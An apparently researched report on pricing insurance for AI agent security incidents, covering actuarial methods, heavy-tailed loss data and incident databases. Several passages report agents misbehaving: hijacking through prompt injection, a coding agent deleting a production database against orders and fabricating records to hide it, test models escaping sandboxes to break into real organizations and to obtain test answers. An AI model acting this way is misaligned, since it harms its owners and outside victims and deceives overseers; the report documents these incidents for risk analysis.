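# Estimating the frequency and severity of AI agent security incidents from very little data

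## What insurers estimate and why AI agents are hard to rate

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, such as a web browser, a company database or a payment system, with little or no human approval of each step. An agent security incident occurs when an agent's actions lead to unauthorized access, disclosure, theft, destruction or loss of service. To set a sensible premium for covering such incidents, insurers need to estimate how often they will happen and how much each will cost. For house fires and car crashes, insurers base both estimates on decades of claims, but agents came into wide business use only in the mid-2020s, so there are almost no claims to draw on.

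Insurers carry the risk from AI agents even though it is hard to rate. Cyber insurance pays for ransom demands, business interruption, system recovery, forensic work and legal costs. The reinsurer Munich Re valued that market at nearly $15 billion for 2025, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Some losses from agents will fall on cyber policies and some on older liability policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that neither name the risk nor exclude it. Insurers did not set a price for this "silent coverage".

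### Three kinds of incident

Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, ranks systems by autonomy, from chatbots that only draft text, to copilots that prepare an action for a person to approve, to agents that carry out transactions or change files themselves, and then to teams of agents and agents that control machinery. Developers can build any of these on the same model. Zhu treats the degree of autonomy as a first-order rating variable because it affects both the frequency and the size of claims. For example, a model that drafts invoices can make a mistake in one, and if it also has access to the payment system, it can pay the wrong invoice.

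Incidents also differ in who, if anyone, intends harm. In a hijacking, an attacker misdirects someone else's agent, usually through prompt injection. A language model reads its owner's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so an attacker can plant instructions in that material, and the agent may carry them out with its owner's permissions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will later open. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for this by August 2026. A single weak point can expose many agents. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes a database key that the security firm Wiz found in the source code of Moltbook, a forum where agents post and humans only read. Anyone with the key could rewrite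 the posts that thousands of agents were reading and acting on.

Overreach, in which an agent goes beyond what its owner authorized, can happen without an attacker. Trout and colleagues cite a case in which the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite orders to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to cover the loss. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes another coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read through the computer's stored variables and leaked live passwords.

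AI models have overreached in their developers' own testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models tasked with breaking into fictional targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and they broke into the systems of three real organizations. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It also changed its diagnosis, from something close to an operational failure to reckless behavior and biased reasoning by the models. An insurer recording the cause of a claim would have had to change the entry within weeks. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions, and companies don't file claims for intrusions they haven't noticed.

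In an agent-assisted attack, the agent follows a criminal user's instructions. Spain's data protection agency reported the country's first such breach of personal data in September 2026. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agent logged in, searched the application for vulnerabilities, and used what it found to alter personal data and open invoices. Such attacks need little skill. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one beginner's attacks.

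Some cases straddle these lines. An autonomous agent found a flaw in Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, and within two hours it could rewrite the standing instructions that governed Lilli's behavior. That is an attack by one AI system that opens the way to hijacking another. The distinctions still matter, because each kind of incident calls for its own arithmetic:

- The frequency of hijackings depends on how often agents read material from strangers, how much of that material carries an attack, and how often the attack works. A laboratory can measure how often an attack works. Owners largely decide how much outside material their agents read, while the share of it that carries an attack depends on criminals, who change their methods when defenses improve.
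- Overreach behaves more like a product defect or an industrial accident. Its frequency is the number of agent runs times the chance of a harmful action per run, and its severity depends heavily on what the owner allowed the agent to touch.
- Agent-assisted attacks can hit companies that use no agents at all. Their frequency depends on how many attackers there are and how cheaply they can work, so ordinary cyber losses make a reasonable baseline to adjust.

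QBE's global head of cyber told Reuters, in a story carried by Claims Journal, that the insurer regards AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". That description fits agent-assisted attacks well but overreach poorly, since overreach may involve no intruder or stolen password, only an agent using access that somebody deliberately gave it.

### Frequency, severity and exposure

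Frequency is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. Severity is the cost of one incident. Exposure is the amount of activity or insured value that could produce a loss, such as one policy in force for a year or a million agent runs. A run is one task from start to finish.

Whether risk appears to be rising or falling can depend on the unit used to measure it. Trout and colleagues compare an index of incidents involving the most capable AI systems with an index of how much people used those systems. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They call the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and the incident index combines many kinds of misuse and harmful output, so it does not measure agent security. But an insurer that counted only incidents would have seen risk rising while the rate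 per use fell. An insurer that based premiums on a client's revenue or headcount could miss the jump in usage that tends to come when a company moves from a pilot to full production.

An insurer's loss for a year is the sum of a random number of random amounts. Write N for the number of incidents and X₁, X₂ and so on for their costs. The year's total is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

and, provided the costs all come from the same distribution and do not depend on how many incidents there are, its mean is

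E[S] = E[N] × E[X].

Insurers call this mean the average annual loss. An imaginary insurer with 1,000 policies expects 0.02 incidents per policy each year, at a mean cost of $150,000 per incident. E[N] is 20, and the average annual loss is 20 × $150,000, or $3 million. If each client pays $5,000, premiums come to $5 million, and the expected loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, is 60%. The other 40% has to cover expenses, profit and the capital held against bad years. If the true frequency is 0.04, the average annual loss doubles to $6 million, the loss ratio rises to 120%, and the insurer loses money in an ordinary year.

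The average leaves out how bad a year can get. Pain (2023), in *Cyber Risk Accumulation*, sets out the standard procedure. The actuary fits one probability distribution to the number of incidents and another to their cost, then combines the two, either analytically or by simulation. A simulation draws a number of incidents for one imaginary year, draws a cost for each, adds them up, and repeats this many thousands of times. The share of simulated years in which the total is larger than a given amount is the exceedance probability for that amount, and plotting it for every amount gives the exceedance curve. The return period is one divided by the exceedance probability. For the imaginary insurer, with a limit of $5 million on each policy, three points on the curve might be:

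| Yearly loss greater than | Probability in any year | Return period | Loss ratio at that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 10% | 10 years | 120% |
| $10 million | 1% | 100 years | 200% |
| $12 million | 0.5% | 200 years | 240% |

A 1-in-200-year loss has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, or about 5% over a decade. The premium depends mostly on the average, while the capital an insurer must hold depends on the bottom rows of the table, where large single losses dominate. If incidents arrive independently and at a steady rate, the variance of the yearly total is the expected number of incidents times the expected squared cost of one, E[N] × E[X²]. Because the cost is squared, one loss of $5 million adds as much to the variance as 2,500 losses of $100,000. A short claims record will probably contain no losses that large.

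### What ordinary pricing takes for granted

These calculations work well when an insurer covers many similar exposures, losses are mostly independent, the process that causes them is stable, and the worst case is bounded. Cyber risk already fit these conditions poorly, and AI agents make the fit worse. For cyber risk, Pain lists the problems of a short loss history, human adversaries who respond to each new defense, and malware that spreads from firm to firm.

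AI agents are hard to rate partly because their risks vary widely. A startup's internal coding agent might delete a codebase, while a bank's voice agent might give customers harmful financial advice. Even two agents of the same type carry different risks if only one has output filters and human review. Agents' losses are also correlated, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to the figure Trout and colleagues use. One defect could therefore affect thousands of policyholders at once.

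The process that produces losses is changing quickly. The length of the tasks that agents can finish on their own has been doubling about every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. Last year's losses came from agents that many companies have since replaced.

A limit caps what the insurer pays under one policy, but the limits in the example above add up to $5 billion, so in the worst case the insurer would owe that much after collecting $5 million in premiums. Trout and colleagues see signs that the largest single losses are growing. Their examples are a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented in 2022 and a 2025 lawsuit over false AI search results that allegedly cost a solar company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Neither was a security incident, so this is weak evidence about agents, though a heavy tail (a few very large losses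 making up much of the total) would not be surprising.

Reuters interviewed eight executives at major companies, as well as analysts, and concluded that AI-driven losses were hard to price because there was relatively little claims data and the AI industry was still working out what autonomous models could do (Claims Journal, August 2026). Some of the missing data may be in claims on other types of insurance. The insurer Allianz Commercial finds that many AI losses fall under cyber, directors' liability or product liability insurance, and that most insurers cannot yet track them (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*).

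Better filing would solve only part of the problem. When an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, it was hard to reconstruct what it had done and why. Li, an actuary, attributes the underwriting problem to thin audit trails and to behavior that can vary from one run to the next on the same input. Even accurate counts leave wide uncertainty when they are small. An insurer that sees exactly one agent claim in a year can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the expected number is between about 0.03 and 5.6.

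### Evidence that can stand in for a claims history

Cyber insurers also started without extensive claims histories. Zhu points out that cyber insurance matured before they had them, through exposure assessment, scenarios and work on accumulation (the build-up of policies that one event could hit together). Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* finds little in common among the approaches of companies now selling AI liability cover, which include performance warranties, adversarial testing, governance reviews and models built on litigation.

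The nearest substitute for data on agent losses is the record of past cyber losses, nearly all of which involved no agent. Public incident reports, surveys and the few existing claims cover agents directly but omit a great deal. Agent logs with a known number of runs provide a denominator for incident rates, and tests can expose an agent to attacks before deployment. Near misses, events that caused little loss but could have caused much more, give some idea of loss sizes that have not yet occurred. For the largest losses, modelers write catastrophe scenarios and trace the shared dependencies through which one fault could reach many companies. Where there is nothing to count, they can use structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting, testing and combining experts' probability estimates. An insurer then has to decide how much weight to give each source in the price.

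## Borrowing from past cyber losses

An insurer with no claims for a new risk usually starts from the rate for a similar, older risk. Suppose a company wants cover for an AI customer service agent that can open account records. The insurer might start with what it charges companies of that size for data breaches, raise the rate because the agent reads messages from strangers, and lower it if a person must approve any export of data. The starting rate comes from past losses, but these adjustments are mostly judgment. The insurer then corrects the rate as claims arrive.

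### How new claims displace a borrowed rate

Actuaries make the correction by credibility weighting:

estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × borrowed rate

Z is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises as the insurer's own data accumulate. For example, an insurer with 1,000 policies might borrow a frequency of 0.02 incidents per policy-year from ordinary cyber cover. It expects 20 claims in the first year and gets 40, so its own rate is 0.04. A traditional rule gives a group's own data full weight only at 1,082 claims, because when that many are expected, the actual count will fall within 5% of the expected number 90% of the time. Below that, Z is the square root of the ratio of claims to 1,082, which here is √(40/1,082), or 0.19. The new estimate is 0.19 × 0.04 + 0.81 × 0.02, or about 0.024.

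That is a timid response. If the borrowed rate were right and claims arrived independently, the chance of 40 or more in a year would be less than 1 in 10,000. The rule allows for noise in the new claims but not for the possibility that the borrowed rate is a poor fit. A formula from the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann allows for both:

Z = n / (n + K)

Here n is the number of policy-years, and K is the variance of one policy's yearly claim count divided by the variance of the true rate around the borrowed one. If claims are independent, the variance of one policy's count is about equal to its rate, 0.02. An actuary who thinks the analogy is close might put the standard deviation of the true rate around the borrowed one at 0.002. Then K is 0.02/0.002², or 5,000, Z is 0.17, and the estimate is 0.023. An actuary who thinks the borrowed rate could easily be off by 0.01 gets a K of 200, a Z of 0.83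 and an estimate of 0.037. At $150,000 per incident, the estimated yearly loss is $3.5 million for the first actuary and $5.5 million for the second. If premiums come to $5 million, the first would expect a profit and the second would not, even though both saw the same 40 claims, because they judged the analogy differently before any claims came in.

The formula also assumes that old claims stay relevant. Trout and colleagues doubt this for agents. They expect insurers' usual approach to a new risk, offering limited cover and expanding it as loss data build up, to fail because the data will always lag behind the technology. As a rough illustration, if each year's claims lose half their relevance every year, an insurer with 1,000 policies never has more than the equivalent of 2,000 policy-years of data. With a K of 5,000, Z then never rises above 0.29.

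### Where early cyber insurers found their rates

Cyber insurers faced the same problem, and some of their reasoning is on file because US states regulate insurance rates. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings and found explanations of how the insurer set its prices in 56 of them. Insurers had used outside reports, guesswork, competitors' prices, their own underwriters' experience, and rates for other kinds of insurance.

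Some insurers borrowed from distantly related sources. One took its frequencies from a 2011 survey of computer crime and a second industry survey, and part of its severity data from a 2003 business journal. Another used ten years of trends in fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage other people's money, such as pension funds. It argued that the two kinds of cover had similar limits and that their claims would develop similarly. A third said it could not base credibility on claim counts because it had had no claims in three years.

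Many insurers looked at competitors' prices when setting their own. Insurance professionals told Romanosky and colleagues that this was common and appropriate. In a slide presentation of the study, the researchers paraphrased one such explanation as "We're using someone else's guess." The practice may be appropriate for a single company, but it is risky across a market because prices can converge without anyone having evidence that they are right.

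The filings contained 69 distinct rate schedules. Nineteen set a flat rate, mostly for small businesses. In one, the insurer assumed a 0.20% yearly chance of a computer attack and a mean cost of $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It set aside 35% of the premium for expenses and profit, so it charged $99.60/0.65, or $153. The other 50 schedules began with a base rate that depended on the company's size and then applied multipliers. In one, the base rate was $5,000 for a company with up to $100 million in assets. The industry multiplier ran from 0.85 for farms and builders to 1.20 for healthcare and data aggregators. Thirty-nine of the 50 also adjusted the price for answers to security questions.

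In their questionnaires, insurers asked mainly how many records a company held and how sensitive those records were. They asked little about its technical infrastructure or its dependence on other firms. This made sense while the main worry was stolen personal data.

### Heavy tails

Claims correct a bad frequency estimate fairly quickly. A bad severity estimate can survive for years, because the losses that would expose it are rare. Actuaries therefore often model large losses separately, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with rare and very large observations. They choose a high threshold u and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the losses above it. The probability that a loss X exceeds the threshold by more than y, given that it exceeds the threshold at all, is

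P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale parameter β sets the typical size of the excess. The shape parameter ξ sets how slowly the probability falls as losses grow. When ξ is positive, the probability of a very large loss falls as a power of its size, with exponent 1/ξ. Researchers often report this exponent as α, so a small α means a large ξ and a heavy tail.

The mean excess is the area under this curve, which is β/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1 and infinite otherwise. At ξ = 1, doubling a loss amount far out in the tail halves the chance of exceeding it, so losses between $20 million and $40 million add as much to the mean as losses between $10 million and $20 million. Each further doubling adds the same amount again, so the total grows without limit. When ξ is above 1, each doubling adds more than the one before it.

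No company can lose an infinite amount, so when the calculated mean is infinite, the average loss in practice depends on the largest possible loss, which is hard to estimate from past claims. The table below gives the mean payment for a loss that exceeds $1 million, assuming a Pareto tail above that amount.

| Most the insurer can pay | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1.8 million | $2.6 million | $3.5 million |
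| $10 million | $1.9 million | $3.3 million | $5.3 million |
| $100 million | $2.0 million | $5.6 million | $19.0 million |
| $1 billion | $2.0 million | $7.9 million | $62.2 million |

An insurer that assumes a shape parameter of 0.5 when the true value is 2 underestimates its mean payment by about half if the policy limit is $5 million, but by a factor of 31 if the limit is $1 billion. Low limits are therefore a sensible way to enter a market where nobody knows how heavy the tail of losses is, at least for losses that affect one policy at a time.

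### What the loss data show

Counts of stolen records have the heaviest tails. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, analyzed 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each between January 2007 and April 2015. The exponent α fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over the period, so ξ rose from about 1.8 to 2.7. At these values, the mean would be infinite if breaches had no maximum size. Wheatley et al. estimated a maximum of about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half in five years.

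Breaches have since exceeded that ceiling. In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) assembled 1,713 US breaches of more than 10,000 records from 2005 to September 2017, the largest of which involved 3 billion. The largest values in a sample are a weak guide to the largest possible loss, but with a tail this heavy, the mean depends on that maximum.

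In the newer data, only hacks by outsiders showed a worsening trend. Hacks of more than 10,000 records became 8% more frequent each year, and hacks of more than a million records became 19% more frequent. For hacks since 2014, the estimated α was about 0.35 (ξ of about 2.9), based on 167 breaches of more than 25,000 records. But a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, fit those breaches as well as a Pareto distribution with a maximum, even though the two differ greatly beyond the largest observed loss.

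Hacks also arrived in clusters. The variance of the half-yearly counts was 2 to 3.5 times the mean, whereas the two would be equal if hacks were independent. An insurer that assumes independence will rely too much on a single year's claims.

Wheatley and colleagues also predicted how many records would be hacked in the US in the second half of 2018. Their median was 0.5 billion, with about a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. They report that the outcome was close to the median, but in the body of the paper they give the observed total as 4.5 billion, which would be near the 90th percentile of their forecast. Whichever is correct, the forecast range is so wide that six months of data would be unlikely to contradict it.

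Insurers pay in dollars, and a breach with ten times the records costs less than ten times as much. If cost grows with the number of records to the power b, the exponent for dollar losses is α divided by b. Wheatley and colleagues cite two estimates of b: 0.76, from breaches of up to 100,000 records, and 0.3, from data that include larger ones. With α at 0.35, the dollar exponent is 0.46 using the first estimate and 1.17 using the second. The mean loss is finite only if this exponent is above 1, so whether it is finite depends on how the cost per record falls in very large breaches, for which there are few data.

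Other researchers started with financial losses. Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk*, searched 22,075 operational losses in a commercial database and found 994 that involved cyber risk. Their later sample had 1,579 losses, with a median of $1.5 million and a mean of $43 million. In *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019), they used a threshold of the kind described above to separate "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks". This split is useful to an insurer looking for a rate to borrow, because everyday losses are numerous enough to support an average, while the estimate for extreme losses depends on a handful of cases.

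A smaller European sample gives lower figures. ÖffSchOR, a German database of publicly disclosed losses, mostly at financial firms, contains 207 cyber losses with known amounts. About a fifth exceed €13.2 million. A tail fitted to the logarithms of the losses has a shape parameter of 1.56, which is not directly comparable with the figures above but also implies an infinite mean. For a municipal bank, one incident in 100 would exceed €69.5 million. Eling and Wirfs had simulated €422 million for a bank of comparable size.

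Studies disagree even on whether the mean loss is infinite. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2022), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, combined three of the main loss databases, and their later estimates imply an infinite mean in most cases. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) reports a finite mean, estimated with a method that chooses the threshold automatically.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which losses each database includes. An insurer that borrows a severity curve fitted to one of them inherits the effects of that selection. Eling and Wirfs's later sample starts at $100,000, which removes small losses and raises the average. ÖffSchOR depends on press coverage and picks up losses outside Europe mainly when they are large. Reports also arrive late, and when Eling and colleagues corrected for the delay, they found that the number of cyber incidents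 was growing faster than the raw counts suggested, while the typical loss was getting smaller. *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses of German organisations* argues more broadly that nobody can confirm whether the public databases behind this research are complete or representative.

### How ransomware upset the prices

Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, severely tested these borrowed rates. Most of the early rate schedules started from a company's size and industry, and the questionnaires concentrated on its records. Answers about records were little help in predicting ransomware losses, which depend heavily on how long operations stop. A manufacturer with few customer records could therefore suffer a very large loss.

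The number of attackers also changed. Criminal groups began renting out ready-made ransomware, which let people without technical skills carry out attacks, and attacks surged between 2019 and 2022, according to the insurance broker RPS's *2026 Q1 Cyber Market Update* (2026). Insurers' yearly ransomware losses rose from about $500 million in 2019 to $4–6 billion by 2025, according to Weiss's Casualty Actuarial Society article *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?* (2026). Part of that growth came from wider insurance coverage rather than more crime. At one global broker, the share of clients buying cyber cover rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020.

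Insurers responded by raising prices and reducing cover. *Cyber Insurance*, by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites a survey of brokers in which more than half of the respondents' clients saw prices rise by 10% to 30% in late 2020. Insurers also cut the limits they offered to some sectors, including healthcare and education. A price rise of that size would not offset a large increase in claim frequency. If claims double and push the loss ratio from 60% to 120%, a 30% increase in premiums brings it down only to 92%.

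When attacks then slowed, many insurers cut premiums and dropped restrictions on ransomware cover that had protected their profits, according to RPS, which adds that ransomware has since returned. Competition was still holding prices down in 2025. The rating agency Fitch found that the number of US cyber policies grew by about 34% that year while prices softened, according to the trade magazine Rough Notes. A rate borrowed from the cyber market in 2026 therefore reflects competition between insurers as well as evidence about losses.

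Insurers could recover from the ransomware surge because most cyber policies last a year, which lets them change the price or terms at renewal. They will have the same protection with agents if they notice the change in their claims, which may take some work. The yearly US filings described in the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* have covered claims, premiums, losses and policies in force. An insurer or regulator could not tell from those totals how many claims involved an agent.

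### Which agent losses resemble old ones

Past cyber losses are more useful for estimating the severity of agent incidents than their frequency. If an agent exposes 100,000 customer records, the company has to notify the same customers and answer to the same regulators as it would after a hack, so past breach costs are a reasonable guide to the cost. They don't help much in estimating how often agents will expose records, because that depends on how many tasks the agents run and what they can access.

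Past accidents may be the best match for AI agent incidents. In the breaches where Wheatley and colleagues could identify both the cause and the sector, accidental disclosures account for 1.8 billion of 10.4 billion records, and their sizes have been roughly stable over time. An agent that publishes a confidential file by mistake belongs with those cases, and an insurer that priced this risk using data on hacks would probably overstate the chance of extreme losses. Estimates can also be adjusted for company size. In the 2015 study by Wheatley and colleagues, both the frequency and the size of large breaches rose with a company's market value to the power 0.6, so a company with ten times the market value would have about four times the rate of large breaches. For agents, the amount of data one agent can access may be a better measure than company size.

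One of the early filings also provides a usable precedent for deleted data. It priced data restoration, data re-creation and system restoration separately, using surveys and published repair rates. A technician who rebuilds a database does much the same work whether a criminal, an employee or an agent erased it. The borrowed cost will be too low if the agent also deleted the backups or invented replacement records that someone has to find and remove.

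There is less data on overreach because cyber insurers have concentrated on criminals. Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025) note in *Cyber Risk* that traditional industrial liability insurance has typically covered losses without malice. They also find that computer scientists built most incident databases to improve security, so these databases often omit the cost of incidents. An actuary pricing overreach would have to look in professional liability and industrial accident claims, where the insurer may not have recorded that software was involved.

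Some agent losses have no good precedent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to get the answers to a security test. Snape (2026), in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*, quotes Richard Ford of the cyber risk modeling company CyberCube, who found it notable that the intrusion came from "an otherwise-benign AI task". Past cyber claims can be used to estimate the cost of such an intrusion, but no class of past events can be used to estimate how often software will break into a stranger's network to finish its assignment. There is also no good precedent for a faulty model update that makes thousands of companies' agents misbehave on the same day. Cloud outages are similar in scale, but misbehaving agents keep working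 instead of stopping.

### When attackers use agents

Agent-assisted attacks seem easiest to estimate because ordinary cyber claims provide both a frequency and a severity. But those claims come from years when attacks took more human labor.

In the JADEPUFFER extortion campaign, which the security company Sysdig documented, a person chose the target and an AI agent managed the rest of the attack. William Altman of CyberCube told Snape that the cost of a skilled team used to limit how many attacks were worth running. Suppose an attempt costs a gang $20,000 and one victim in ten pays. The gang then profits only from ransoms above $200,000. If an agent cuts the cost to $200, ransoms above $2,000 are enough, and many small companies become worth attacking. An insurer would then see more claims but a lower average claim, and if it tracked only severity, it would think the risk was improving.

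Altman called the campaign "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses", but he thought modelers should re-examine any model that assumes attackers must be selective. That seems right, because one campaign shows that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen.

Evidence of greater capability came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave it to more than 50 companies to strengthen their defenses, and in June it released a model of the same class, with safeguards, for general use. Weiss reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also finished a simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten tries. The institute could not say whether Mythos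 would succeed against well-defended systems.

None of these results converts directly into a claim frequency. Some security experts said older models could already find many of the same flaws when skilled people directed them. Defenders have the new models too, and Weiss notes a growing view that AI may help them more than it helps attackers. The balance could differ between policyholders, because a large bank can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, while a dental practice may not know it has one.

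Weiss suggests that actuaries revisit their frequency assumptions, in ordinary pricing and in catastrophe models, and give more weight to how vulnerable each company is and how well it can recover. In practice, that means multiplying the borrowed frequency by a factor for the expected change, and varying that factor by type of client. Small businesses on flat rates leave the least room for error. In the $153 policy described above, the expected loss equals the premium once the yearly chance of an attack rises from 0.20% to 0.31%.

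## Public reports, surveys and claims involving agents

Past cyber losses are a poor guide to how often agents will cause incidents, so insurers also look for incidents involving an agent. Public databases contain several hundred of these. Researchers and volunteers built most of the databases to help developers avoid repeating each other's mistakes, a purpose that seldom required knowing what an incident cost.

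### How an incident gets into a database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on contributors to submit sources, usually news articles. An editor then decides whether each source describes a new event or one already on file. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Editors judge the system's part by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They record allegations without investigating them. They also leave out most cases in which a built-in safeguard worked, although an insurer would want to know about these. For example, if an agent tries to delete a database and its own permission settings stop it, editors normally don't record the attempt.

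*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents in the first half of 2026. Only 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions, so the count depends a good deal on what those people happen to read.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software to compile its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans about 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then pick out the incidents and the hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, and summarize each one. The OECD does not verify the stories. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents when AIID had 1,460, although Mengesha and colleagues think the two draw on much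 the same sources.

The monitor's entry on Anthropic's test intrusions, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, is typical. It gives the number of victims and lists economic and reputational harm, but it doesn't give a monetary value for the harm or the number of test runs. It attributes the intrusions to misconfigured test environments, an explanation that Anthropic has since revised. It also classifies the models' task as "event/anomaly detection", although they were trying to break into computers.

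A newer collection, *The Agent Incident Registry*, focuses on agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), whose employer sells agent security products, searched 17 kinds of sources and compiled 487 records. Of these, 285 are vulnerabilities that researchers reported or attacks that they demonstrated, and only five of those harmed anyone. The other 202 are real attacks, or failures that involved no attacker, and 179 of them did harm. The overall share of records with harm, 38%, therefore depends mainly on how much security research people published.

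The same problem can produce a false rating factor, leading an underwriter to charge more for autonomy without good evidence. In the registry's main sample, 54% of the records on fully autonomous agents involve harm, compared with 8% for agents that need a person's approval. But 23 of the 25 records in the second group come from security research. When Kumar and colleagues gave each autonomy level the same mix of record types across the whole registry, the share of records involving harm ranged only from 34% to 45% and did not rise steadily with autonomy. Autonomy may still raise risk, as Zhu argues, but we can't tell from these records.

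### Missing costs and missing denominators

AIID's incident form has fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems, but none for a dollar loss or the number of agents in use. Journalists rarely learn what an incident cost, and victims have little reason to publish it. Kumar and colleagues dropped financial loss from their analysis because too few sources reported it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator but still could not determine the costs. When a company's filings did not mention the relevant risk, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost.

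A missing cost can also be recorded as zero. agentrisk (2026), a one-person collection of 18 incidents, lists the Replit deletion as a $0 loss. Its first five entries average about $59,000, but three of them are zeros. If those zeros mean only that nobody published a cost, the average should cover just the other two entries, which raises it to $149,000. The larger of those two, a $250,000 cryptocurrency payment, has no source of its own.

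Without a measure of use, even a complete count of incidents would not give a frequency. Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw counts mix three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents recorded

An insurer wants the middle one. A rise in recorded incidents could come from any of the three.

### The incident-to-usage index

Trout and colleagues tried to adjust for exposure by dividing an index of incidents by an index of usage. The resulting ratio fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, as described earlier. Their incident index averages four series.

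| Series | What it counts | What can change it besides harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports about generative or frontier AI | Press interest |
| OpenAI disclosures | Notices under EU law, moderation actions, reports to a US child protection center | Spending on detection |
| Anthropic disclosures | Banned accounts, reports to the same center | Spending on detection |
| Lawsuits | 173 suits filed from 2023 to 2025 | Lawyers' readiness to sue |

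The usage index combines five series: monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed (the small pieces of text that models read and write), and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts twice to balance the other four series, which mostly reflect consumers.

Trout and colleagues divided each series by its 2023 value and averaged the results. By 2025, the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26, a ratio of 0.196.

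They then recalculated the ratio with one or two series removed, in 45 combinations, and it fell clearly in 44. In the exception, the incident index contained only the two companies' disclosures, which have little data for 2023. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 45 versions draw on the same nine series and share their biases. Removing ChatGPT's weekly users raises the usage index from 19.26 to 33.58. Dropping one of six equally weighted positive numbers can raise their average from 19.26 to at most 23.1, so the handling of series with no 2023 value probably explains the rest of the increase.

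The biggest uncertainty is the share of incidents that anyone records. If that share also fell to a fifth of its 2023 level, say from 10% to 2%, the true rate per unit of use did not change. Trout and colleagues suspect that public reports miss a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine. Company disclosures probably have the opposite bias, because better detection finds more violations. In the one comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by about 12%, compared with an average fall of 56% a year in the full index.

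None of the series covers agents alone. The lawsuits include copyright disputes, a banned account may mean that harm was prevented, and most of the usage is people chatting. Three yearly points are also too few to test whether the trend is more than noise. The index is some evidence that incidents do not grow in proportion to usage, but an insurer can't multiply it by a client's agent runs to estimate the number of claims. The index comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures agents and benefits if clients and investors believe the risk is manageable. The company did publish the index's weaknesses, and it argues in the same report that agents are becoming harder to insure.

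### What surveys can add

Surveys can include incidents that never made the news. In September and October 2026, the security company RSA sponsored a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders at organizations with at least 2,500 employees. Hinton (2026) reports in *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* that 40.7% of them said an AI agent had led to a security incident at their organization.

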